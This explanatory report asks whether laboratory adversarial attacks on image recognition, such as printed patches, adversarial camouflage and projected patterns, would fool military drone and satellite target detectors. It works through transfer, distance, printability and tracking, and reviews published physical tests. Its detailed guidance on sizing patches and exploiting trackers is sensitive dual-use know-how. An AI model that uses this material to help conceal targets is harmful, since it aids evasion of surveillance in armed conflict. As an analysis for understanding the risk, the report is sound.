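# Do laboratory adversarial attacks on image recognition work on the battlefield?

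## What the attacks are and what it means for them to transfer

An adversarial attack on image recognition is a deliberate change to an object, a scene or an image file that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these attacks intensively since 2013, mostly on ordinary photographs, and have fooled models with printed patches, painted patterns and altered sensor signals. Armed forces now use related models to find possible targets in drone video and satellite images. Specialists disagree about whether an attack that works in a laboratory would also work against these military models in war.

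An adversarial attack aims to fool image recognition software without hiding the object from people. For example, a drone circling at a distance might film a supply truck parked at the edge of a wood, while software marks any vehicle in each frame of the video. The truck's owner could fix a coloured panel to the roof, with a pattern computed so that the software marks nothing but a person watching the video still sees a truck. Throwing a net over the truck would instead hinder both people and software.

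### How training fixes what a model recognises

The simplest recognition model is a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. The drone needs an object detector, which finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and names it. It gives every candidate box a confidence score and discards those below a set threshold. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military term for software that finds and identifies targets in sensor data. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes its basic design as a first stage that picks out anything unusual, followed by a classifier that rejects clutter and names what remains. According to the chapter, most ATR systems actually provide aided recognition, which reduces the workload of a human operator who still takes part in the decision.

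An image recognition model learns what a truck looks like from examples, not from rules that someone writes. Engineers collect images, people label them with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called the loss. After training, the parameters stay fixed until someone retrains the model, so the model responds to whatever regularities in the examples helped lower the loss. These may be textures or shadows that no person would use to recognize a truck.

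Images unlike the training examples, called out-of-distribution images, can therefore cause errors without any enemy action. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available detectors on new footage of military and civilian vehicles, some of it in snow or rain, and concluded that training on military images remains crucial. Radar recognition also depends on labelled examples, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

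### The change that raises the loss

An attacker turns the training procedure round. In training, the images stay as they are while the algorithm changes the parameters to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to make the loss large, looking for the change d that maximises

L(f(x + d), y), with d inside a set limit.

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and d lists the amount to add to each value. The trained model is f, so f(x + d) is its output for the altered image. The correct answer, "truck", is y, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from y. Without a limit on d, the attacker could simply replace the truck with a picture of an empty field. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018) caps the overall size of the change at a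 small number. If the altered image yields a wrong output, it is an adversarial example.

Small changes to many pixels can fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose that, near a particular image, the model's score for "truck" behaves like a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If every pixel shifts by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If each pixel instead shifts by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, a hundred times as much. An attacker who has the model can calculate those directions from its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. This may also be why attacks can be fragile, since the shifts no longer match the weights once the model or the view changes, and their effect falls towards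 that of random noise.

The truck's owner cannot faintly adjust every pixel of a landscape. With an adversarial patch, d is zero outside a bounded area, but inside it the pattern can use any colours the printer can produce. The quantity to optimise also changes. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compute patterns that lower a detector's highest "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains any object. If that score falls far enough, the detector draws no box.

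All this assumes that the attacker has the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box only if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, treat these as the ends of a spectrum and expect a real enemy to fall in between. The truck's owner may guess the general type of model but would struggle to test images on the drone's software without getting hold of a drone. White-box results are still useful for testing the worst case, but they do not estimate what an ordinary opponent would achieve.

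### Pixels or scenes, hiding or inventing

Early attacks altered the image file itself. To do that in war, an enemy would have to break into the network between the camera and the model, and Zhang and colleagues observe that an intruder there could launch more destructive attacks than a subtle change to some pixels. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, accordingly puts strong cyber defence first among the protections against most adversarial attacks. Cyber defence does not stop physical attacks, which change the scene, for example by painting a roof, and let the defender's own camera carry the pattern to the model. Researchers still usually begin with digital images, which is why *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes digital attacks as hard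 to carry out in the real world but the basis of physical ones.

Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. Hiding the truck causes a false negative, in which the software misses a target that is present. A decoy causes a false positive, a report of a target that is not there. In the RAND scenario, a flood of false positives ties up the people who must check each one, possibly until they stop trusting the system. Some attacks leave the box around the truck in place and change only its label, which may serve the owner as well as hiding it if the drone's operators have asked only for trucks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) also lists attacks on software that follows objects over time, which make it swap the identities of two objects or track an object that does not exist.

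### Three kinds of transfer

The owner of the truck cannot inspect the enemy's model or edit its images, so the attack has to work on a model and images other than the ones used to compute it. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the word for three separate achievements.

*Model transfer* means that an attack computed on one model also fools a different model. NIST describes the usual method, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, computes a white-box attack on it and uses the result against the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries between classes of images. The attack is less likely to transfer if the target was trained on different images, has a different architecture or prepares its input images in an unusual way.

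*Physical transfer* means that an attack computed on digital images still works when someone builds it and a camera photographs it. Transfer can fail because printers cannot reproduce every colour, the light changes, or the panel tilts or creases. The camera's height also matters, because from higher up each pixel covers a greater width of ground, called the ground sample distance. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) states that only details of the pattern coarser than the sampling limit reach the model. Attack designers try to compensate with expectation over transformation (EOT), optimising the pattern over many random views, scales and lighting conditions.

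*Field transfer* means that the attack still works against a fielded military system under operational conditions. The enemy chooses the sensor, its height and its angle, may have retrained the model recently, and can check the model's output by other means.

Success in one of these respects does not establish success in the next. A pattern may fool several models as a digital file but lose its effect in print. Another may survive printing because its makers optimised it for the detector used in the test, and then fail on a detector that someone else trained. Even a pattern that passes both tests in a car park has not been tested against a camera several kilometres away or an analyst with a second source. These gaps are easy to overlook because papers use "transfer" in more than one sense. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests its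 patches on detectors other than the one used to train them, which is model transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also applies the word to the passage from simulation to a printed patch.

### What the scores measure

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which an attack causes the intended error, but each research team decides what counts as an error. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts an attack on a person detector as successful when no "person" box has an overlap above 0.5 with the person's true position, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A badly placed box therefore counts as a success for the attacker, although an operator looking at the screen might notice the person at once. Woo and Lee instead measure the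 fall in the objectness score, which can fall without hiding anything. If a patch cuts a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.45, a detector that shows every box scoring above 0.4 still shows the truck.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's accuracy over a collection of images, on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually adds more wrong boxes. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the object classes. The lenient version of mAP accepts a box with an overlap of at least 0.5, while a stricter version averages the results for overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

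Such scores must be compared with the detector's score when it is not under attack. The best ready-made detector that Liezenga and colleagues tried on military scenes only approached an average precision of 30, even without an attack. A fall in mAP also combines missed objects, wrong labels, misplaced boxes and false alarms, so it does not show whether a particular truck went undetected. Because any panel covers part of the truck, a fair test includes a size-matched control, a panel of the same size without the attack pattern, to separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the truck.

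### From the sensor to the strike

Detection is an early step in a longer process. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the pursuit of targets that emerge during an operation into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The drone's detector is used mainly in the first. If it draws a box round the truck, operators point more sensors at the location to confirm what the object is and exactly where it is. They then keep it under continuous watch, check legal and other restrictions, estimate the damage to surroundings and obtain approval. Someone confirms that the target is hostile before the weapon operator receives the order, and sensors gather evidence of the result after the engagement.

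The attack on the truck can fail at several of these points. The drone may pass to one side, where the roof panel is out of view, or the panel may work in some frames and fail in others. Tracking software joins detections across frames, so it can keep tracking a truck that briefly goes undetected. For this reason, Dela Cruz and colleagues warn against judging an attack by single frames. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' outputs into one judgement, may include a radar return that a printed pattern does not change.

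Human review is better suited to catching decoys than to catching targets the software has missed. In the RAND scenario, people can look at only a small part of the incoming data, so they review the positive detections. They won't see a truck the software has missed unless another sensor reports it or someone happens to check the raw video. Nobody orders a closer look in the fix step either, because there is no detection to confirm.

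The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting platform, has most of these links. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone or satellite feeds, a single map combines many kinds of source, and analysts validate the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared that work, but the pace limits how long anyone can spend questioning a label. The chain can be shorter when an armed drone finds a target itself. According to the Air Force doctrine, the find and fix steps may then happen almost simultaneously, without additional sensors, and the approval process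 may shrink too. An adversarial attack that would fail against a large command centre may therefore face fewer obstacles against a single aircraft.

### Warning or curiosity

Some specialists read this research as a warning that military AI is easy to fool. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas that such attacks most immediately affect, and Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022), argues that they could interrupt the whole chain from detection to strike. However, Chen's supporting wargame assigns the disguised target a lower chance of recognition, so it illustrates how a working attack would harm an air force but does not test whether one would work. Others think the research proves fragility only under conditions that favour the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for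 Adversarial Example Research* (2018), asked anyone who studies these attacks as a security problem to name at least one realistic situation in which someone would have reason to use them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) repeats the complaint that academic work often ignores operations and may fail outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues set out to test the impression that the Pentagon's systems are "in constant peril" and judged many attacks that hide objects infeasible in practice, because they demand too much knowledge and cheaper methods of concealment exist. Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that a computed pattern can defeat a detector. They disagree about field transfer, the kind of transfer that outsiders can least easily test, because armed forces do not publish their models and an enemy who had found a working pattern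 would have good reason to keep it secret.

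## What calculation says about distance, printing and repeated looks

The truck's owner can estimate much of what a pattern can do before printing it, because the size of the panel, the resolution of the drone's camera and the number of video frames all limit its effect. The sceptics' most striking numbers come from similar reasoning in the RAND study by Zhang and colleagues. They argue that patches might have to be as large as football fields, and that even a nearly perfect patch would let a vehicle be detected every 3.3 seconds. Both numbers depend on assumptions about the camera and the video that hold for only some sensors.

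### Computing a pattern for many views

A pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to solve this problem. The attacker no longer tries to cause an error in one image, but in the average of many imagined photographs. For a classifier, the method looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

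E[log P(w | t(x′))] − λ E[D(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. P(w | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to w, the wrong label the attacker wants, after the transformation. E is the average over the chosen range of transformations. D measures how different the altered image looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. A patch need not resemble anything, so its designer can leave out the second term.

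A computer cannot average over every possible view, so the algorithm uses a random sample. For the truck's panel, the program would draw a few dozen random views, paste the current pattern onto the roof in each, run the detector and average its scores. It would then trace the calculation backwards, through the simulated camera to the panel, to find how each element of the pattern affects that average. It would shift every element slightly in the helpful direction and repeat the process with new views, often for thousands of rounds.

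Because EOT optimises the average score across views, it can favour a pattern that fails from one direction, which matters when the drone takes many looks. Suppose a detector draws a box whenever its score exceeds 0.5. A pattern that lowers the score to 0.4 in each of ten views hides the truck in all of them. A pattern that scores 0.1 in nine views and 0.9 in the tenth has a lower average, 0.18, so EOT would select it, even though the detector would still find the truck in the tenth view.

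Designing a pattern to work from many views also makes it weaker in each of them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect in simulation on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a separate patch for each of 24 images, with no limit on colours, the model lost 47% of the vehicle pixels that the patch did not cover. With a single patch computed for 855 images, it lost only 6.5%. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. Woo and Lee found that adding weather to the simulation could make the resulting patch less effective.

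### The colours a printer can reproduce

The usual remedy for colours that no printer can mix is to add penalties to the quantity that the program minimises. Woo and Lee use

highest objectness score + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV.

NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern uses colours outside a printable set. TV, total variation, rises when neighbouring elements differ sharply, so keeping it low favours smooth patterns, which a printer and a camera are more likely to preserve. Zhang and colleagues only restricted colour values to the range that an image file allows. Their patches may therefore have lost some of their effect when printed, before distance reduced it further.

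Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the results about 46% less colourful than requested. Restricting a patch to these duller colours made it stronger against three of six standard segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. The particular hues seemed to matter more than their number or strength. The full set of practical constraints, which also covered fine detail, smoothness and a plausible overall design, weakened patches far more. For a 1.2 m patch, it cut the success rate against one segmentation model from 4.2% to 0.1%.

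### Fewer pixels with distance

Distance removes detail in a way that no choice of ink can repair. A patch s metres wide covers s/g pixels in the image, where g is the ground sample distance, the width of ground in one pixel. If the pattern has R elements across its width, the number of elements that fall within one pixel is

ρ = R g / s.

Shrestha and colleagues used R = 256, g = 0.056 m and s = 2.0 m, which gives ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0, or about 7.2. The patch is about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel blends roughly 50 elements into one colour. At 0.30 m per pixel, typical of high-resolution commercial satellite images, the same patch is less than 7 pixels wide and covers about 44 pixels in total, down from about 1,300. Printing the pattern more finely would not help, because a larger R only puts more elements into each pixel. To cover more pixels, the owner needs a wider patch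 or a drone that comes closer.

The detail a drone's camera captures depends on its lens as well as the drone's height. With the wide-angle camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, 0.056 m per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 m, and 0.30 m per pixel to about 210 m. At 210 m, a lens with five times the focal length would restore nearly all the lost detail.

In the simulation, the attack's success rate against one segmentation model fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 m to under 4% at 50 to 63 m. An unoptimised panel of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the decline came from the optimised pattern losing its effect. The same patch barely affected object detectors, and never beat the unoptimised panel by more than 2 percentage points overall. The results therefore show how a working attack weakens with height, but not that such an attack would hide the truck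 from a detector, even at 20 m.

Blending is only part of what distance does. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, point out that designers usually imitate distance by shrinking the pattern, which ignores haze, blur in the camera and the filters that cameras apply to improve a picture. They model haze as

observed colour = object colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd)),

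where d is the distance and β depends on how clear the air is. Once βd reaches about 0.7, half of the contrast between the pattern's colours has gone.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors may only appear robust at long range if attacks fade with distance partly because their designers simulated distance badly. Better simulation exposed another difficulty. Only coarse shapes remain visible from far away, and the coarse shapes that worked at long range differed from those that worked close up. The team therefore used the long-range shapes for distant views and fine texture for near ones.

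Detectors also get worse with distance, which helps the attacker. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes tests in which a person walked from 5 to 30 m away from the camera. Two of the detectors resisted the attack fairly well at close range but did worse at medium and long range, where the person covered fewer pixels and the detectors were less confident to begin with. Whether a patch works at a distance therefore depends on whether its pattern degrades faster than the evidence for the object beneath it.

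### Would a patch have to be the size of a football field?

In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, patches on a Jeep stopped working once the drone filming it rose above about 100 ft. The drone flew no higher than 400 ft and filmed from at most about 0.4 km away, whereas a military aircraft might watch from 250 km, about 625 times as far. Scaling up for that distance, they infer that an enemy would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, which no vehicle could carry and which would suit only stationary targets.

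Scaling a patch in proportion to distance gives enormous sizes because it assumes the same camera at every distance, but at long range that camera could not make out the vehicle. If a 1 m patch worked at 0.4 km, a patch with the same apparent size at 250 km would be 625 m wide. A camera that covers 0.1 m per pixel at 0.4 km would cover more than 60 m per pixel at 250 km, so the entire Jeep would fit inside one pixel and would not need a patch to hide it.

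A useful long-range sensor must have enough magnification to show the vehicle. If a detector needs a 6 m truck to be 20 pixels long, each pixel can cover at most 0.30 m. At that resolution, a 2 m panel on the truck's roof is nearly 7 pixels wide, whether the camera is 200 m or 250 km away. If the pattern needs 36 pixels to work, the panel must be about 11 m wide. That is too big for the truck, but someone could lay it on the ground beside a parked vehicle. The argument therefore holds for concealing moving vehicles from distant cameras, though the panel would be much smaller than a football field.

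Lens size and viewing angle also support RAND's pessimism about very distant views. In visible light, a lens must be about half a metre across to separate points 0.30 m apart at 250 km, and about three metres across to separate points 0.056 m apart, so an aircraft at that range cannot make a fine pattern visible just by zooming in. The angle also makes the attack harder, because an aircraft 25,000 ft up and 250 km away views the truck from less than two degrees above the horizontal, where a 2 m roof panel appears only about 6 cm tall.

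Small attack drones differ because they fly towards their targets. With the wide-angle camera described above, a 2 m panel grows from 7 pixels across at 200 m to about 70 at 20 m. The attacker no longer needs a giant patch, but does need one that works at every scale during the approach. Cheng and colleagues ran into a conflict over this requirement. A patch may also work only near the scale it was trained for. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that patches trained on images about 600 pixels in size performed poorly on images of 1,200 pixels or more, in which people fill a smaller share of the picture.

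The defender can exploit this weakness without moving the drone. Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each image, running models suited to different scales and combining their results. Shrinking a close-up view blurs the pattern but preserves the truck's outline. The method works only if the truck remains recognisable when shrunk, and an attacker who knows about it can include those scales in the EOT calculation, though this weakens the pattern.

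### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND also calculated how often a detector would find a patched truck in drone video. The detector gets a new chance in every frame, typically 30 times a second. If the patch hides the truck in 99% of frames, the detector still finds it in one frame out of 100 on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider that enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to follow the vehicle.

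The interval is an average, so some gaps are longer. If each frame is independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection in n frames is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance of at least one detection is then about 63% in 100 frames and 95% in 300 frames, or ten seconds. To keep that chance below 5% over the ten seconds, the patch must fail in no more than about one frame in 5,800. If failures are independent from frame to frame, success rates that sound impressive for single images are therefore far too low to hide a truck from a patient observer.

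Zhang and colleagues state that assumption only in an endnote, and it describes video poorly. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show a truck from almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so a detector that misses the truck in one will probably miss it in the next. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) call independence unrealistic for detectors that update frequently, because detection depends largely on features of the object and its surroundings. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) makes the same point about a robot that views an object repeatedly.

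In a crude model, the video consists of blocks of similar frames, and the patch either works throughout a block or fails throughout it. The patch still works in 99% of frames overall, but ten seconds of video contain far fewer separate chances for it to fail than if every frame were independent.

| Frames in each block | Separate chances in 10 seconds | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
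| 1 (independent frames) | 300 | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 26% |
| 30 | 10 | 10% |
| 300 | 1 | 1% |

With blocks of one second, the average gap between the patch's failures grows from 3.3 seconds to 100 seconds. The right block length depends on how the drone flies. A drone that hovers over a parked truck may receive nearly the same image for minutes, while one that circles or changes its zoom keeps producing new images on which the patch could fail. Movement is also likely to bring the drone into the few views that an EOT average leaves unprotected. RAND's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a long, circling surveillance flight than for a brief, straight approach.

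### What a tracker does with a brief detection

Detectors produce some false boxes, so trackers usually require confirmation, and a box in a single frame may not raise an alarm. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended settings for self-driving cars at 30 frames a second, under which the tracker starts a new track after six detections in a row and deletes a track after 60 frames without a match.

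RAND's argument fails on its own assumptions under the six-frame rule. If the patch fails in 1% of frames independently, the probability of six failures in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. In ten seconds the detector would very probably find the truck at least once, but the tracker would almost certainly never report it. Correlated failures reverse this result. If failures come in one-second blocks, the blocks are rarer, but each one produces 30 detections in a row, which easily confirms a track.

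A more tolerant tracker could use scattered detections. If frames are independent, a rule that asks for any two detections at the same place within 300 frames would reveal the truck about 80% of the time. It would also produce more false alarms. If the detector wrongly reports a vehicle at a given spot in one frame out of 10,000, and the scene contains 1,000 such spots, the rule creates a false track roughly every 20 seconds. Motro and Ghosh expect false detections to persist from frame to frame, which would make them harder to filter out. So whether RAND's clever algorithm exists depends on how many false alarms the drone's operators will accept.

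Repeated detections also help only if the software connects them. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, though no adversarial attack was involved. The car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the tracking history each time, so it could not predict that the pedestrian would cross its path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems match new detections to known objects regardless of the label the detector assigns.

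If the drone found the truck before the patch took effect, perhaps from the side, the attacker must cause an unbroken run of misses long enough to end the existing track. If frames are independent and the attack succeeds in 99% of them, any particular stretch of 60 frames has a 55% chance of containing no detection. At 90% success the chance falls to about 0.2%. Some trackers drop an object sooner. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses one that does so after nine consecutive misses. Cao and colleagues filmed a person wearing printed patches from a slowly approaching car, and the longest unbroken runs of misses for four kinds of patch were 5, 9, 12 and 69 frames. Three of these would satisfy the nine-frame rule, but only the longest would satisfy the 60-frame rule. The 69-frame run came when the car was less than 4 m away, so the misses were bunched together,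 as one would expect if errors are correlated.

Attackers can also exploit the tracker's memory. In digital tests on driving videos, Jia and colleagues erased the box around a car and created a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker attached the false box to the car's track, calculated a false velocity and followed an empty patch of road after the attack had ended. Three attacked frames were enough nearly every time, whereas erasing the box alone for three frames worked in at most 25% of cases. However, the program computed a new pattern for each attacked frame, and a painted or printed panel on a truck cannot change its pattern between frames.

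## Laboratory and short-range demonstrations against cameras

Calculation can show what limits an adversarial pattern, but finding out whether it works requires building and photographing it. Researchers have done this since at least 2016, usually at ground level, close to the camera and with models anyone can download. Their tests leave little doubt that physical transfer is possible, meaning that a pattern can still work once it is built and photographed. Results are less consistent for model transfer, where a pattern designed against one model is used against another. The truck's owner depends on model transfer because he has no access to the drone's software.

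### Early demonstrations

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made classifiers mislabel photographs by adding changes too faint for people to notice. Some of the altered images also fooled models the team had trained separately, an early sign of model transfer. The changes existed only in image files, so the team did not test the effects of distance or viewing angle.

By 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues laid a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, and the classifier VGG16 changed its label from "banana" to "toaster". They showed this on a single tabletop at close range. The task also suited the attacker because the classifier could give only one label, so the sticker only had to influence that label more than the banana did and didn't need to hide the banana.

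In the same year Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle. They photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints, and the classifier Inception-v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. They had full access to the classifier.

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool a road-sign classifier they had trained themselves. The classifier read the sign as a speed limit in all 15 photographs, taken from 5 to 40 ft away at angles of up to 60 degrees, although the team tried the widest angles only from the shortest distance. It also misread the sign in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot in an approaching car. The team cropped each image to the sign before classifying it, so the experiment did not test whether a detector would have found the sign.

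In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues computed a patch to hide people from YOLOv2, an early version of the fast YOLO object detector. A person would hold the patch at waist height on a piece of cardboard about 40 cm wide. In digital tests with the patch, the detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found without it. The team filmed the printed patch working indoors but did not measure how well it worked at set distances and angles.

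### Patterns worn by people

Clothing has more room for an adversarial pattern than a piece of cardboard. For *AdvSerial*, a team in Beijing printed a pattern on whole garments and used a surveillance camera, mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors, to film people wearing them. In ten videos, the detector YOLOv5n always found people in ordinary clothes. It found people in the printed clothes in 9% of cases when they stood still, 16% when they ran and 36% when they walked. Walking and swinging the arms hide parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's outline.

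At the camera's 25 frames a second, even the 9% rate averages about two detections a second, though they may be clustered. In separate tests from 3 m away, the pattern's success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 fell almost to zero from some angles behind the wearer.

The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* were much smaller, at 24 cm across. The team designed them to lower the detector's confidence, shift its boxes away from the person and disrupt the step that removes duplicate boxes. Volunteers wore the printed patches 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from a camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. The patches worked better at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m.

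In the paper, "long range" means only 1.5 m. The paper does not name the detector used in the physical trials, and the team did not use a size-matched control.

### Camouflage for vehicles

A vehicle shows different surfaces as the camera moves around it, so an adversarial pattern for one must work in three dimensions. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) first built a digital model of a car from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the car as many small, soft-edged ellipsoids. They gave each ellipsoid a surface colour, roughness and metallic sheen that do not depend on the light. Their program could then show how the same paint would look at noon or in fog while it adjusted the surface colours.

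They also tried to correct the weakness of EOT averages, which can conceal the few views from which a pattern fails. Their program keeps a difficulty score s for every combination of angle, distance and lighting, and raises it when the attack does badly there. It picks combination i for the next round with probability

P(i) = e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the program favours difficult combinations. The team set τ to 1. If nine views have a difficulty of 0.1 and a tenth has 0.9, the program picks the tenth about 20% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose at random. The hard view gets twice the attention, though nothing guarantees that the pattern will end up working there.

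In the physical test, Lou and colleagues stuck the printed camouflage on a 1:24 toy Audi and photographed it from all sides, at two camera elevations and three light levels. The camera was 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m from a real car. Over about 1,200 photographs, the average precision of YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, fell from 91 to 28. The team had computed the camouflage on the same detector.

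The test had no random pattern as a control, but the older camouflages that the team tried on the toy car partly serve as one. One left the average precision at 83, which suggests that strange paint alone has little effect. Another, published in 2023, lowered it to 33. Three years of better simulation lowered it by only about four or five more points on this test.

Paint of this kind is conspicuous to people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a German study presented at a military communications conference, starts from patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage. Its program scatters 256 points over a square and gives each one a colour from a fixed palette, such as forest or desert shades. Every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular blotches. The program then moves the points, keeping their colours, until a detector performs as badly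 as possible.

This study is entirely digital, but it has better controls than most physical tests. The researchers compared each optimised pattern with random ones in the same colours. They first replaced all the clothing on computer-generated people with the patterns. In the most successful palette, YOLOv10's average precision was 70 with random blotches and 26 with optimised ones. When they pasted the patterns as patches onto people in ordinary photographs, the optimised versions lowered the score only from 45 to around 40.

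The effect also depended on particular colours being in particular places. When the researchers kept the optimised shapes but recoloured them from another palette, the patterns did no better than random ones. Changing a single colour mattered less, shifting the score by up to 17 points. An army therefore could not compute one design and recolour it for each season. Mud or fading dye might also weaken the effect, although nobody has yet tested this pattern on real cloth.

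### Patterns cast by a projector

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much effectiveness a patch loses when printed. They computed patches for five objects and placed a camera half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch inserted into the image file and 0.90 with the same patch on paper, even though the team used an industrial printer. One of their two attack methods came from the same research as the patches that Zhang and colleagues fixed to their Jeep.

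Biton and colleagues then used a projector instead of a printer. The projector casts a pattern onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and the program runs the detector on the photograph and adjusts the pattern before projecting it again. Because the program works from the photographs, it can compensate for distorted colours and uneven light.

They ran this procedure 81 times on a 33 cm model car, with different projectors, distances, angles and room lighting. The median fall in YOLOv3's confidence was under 1% at half a metre, 16% at 1 m and 77% at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m the detector could not find the car even without a pattern. The attack was most effective where the detector was already close to failing, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to how well it would work when the detector can easily recognise its target. The surface also affected the result, with the projected pattern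 cutting the detector's confidence by 100% on a white cup but by only 45% on a blue one.

Outdoors, the team tested the attack on a full-size parked car and a stop sign, apparently once each, against the YOLOv4 detector. The detector's confidence score fell from 0.95 to zero for the car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for the sign. The team tuned each pattern to one camera's view of a stationary object, so the results do not show what a second camera would have detected. To copy the method, the truck's owner would need a projector aimed at the truck, a camera with the same view as the drone and a working copy of the drone's detector.

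The physical tests differ widely in scale and in the amount of evidence behind them.

| Test | Object | Distance | Amount of testing | Detector and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvSerial*, posture test | People in printed clothes | Not stated for this test | 10 videos | YOLOv5n, 2020 |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | People with a 24 cm patch | 0.5–1.5 m | 180 trials | Not named |
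| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model car | 20–50 cm | About 1,200 photographs | YOLOv3, 2018 |
| Biton and colleagues, outdoors | Full-size car and stop sign | Not stated | Apparently one run each | YOLOv4, 2020 |

Every detector named in the table was nearly five years old or older when the test was published. Researchers have tested newer detectors mainly in digital experiments.

### How much protection secrecy gives

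Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker lacks the exact model. They used a simple classifier and CIFAR-10, a collection of about 60,000 photographs that are only 32 pixels wide and show ten kinds of object, such as trucks and dogs. The classifier normally labelled 73% of the images correctly. The researchers changed every pixel slightly, and computed the changes on a substitute model when the attacker lacked the real one.

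| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training images and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training images only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

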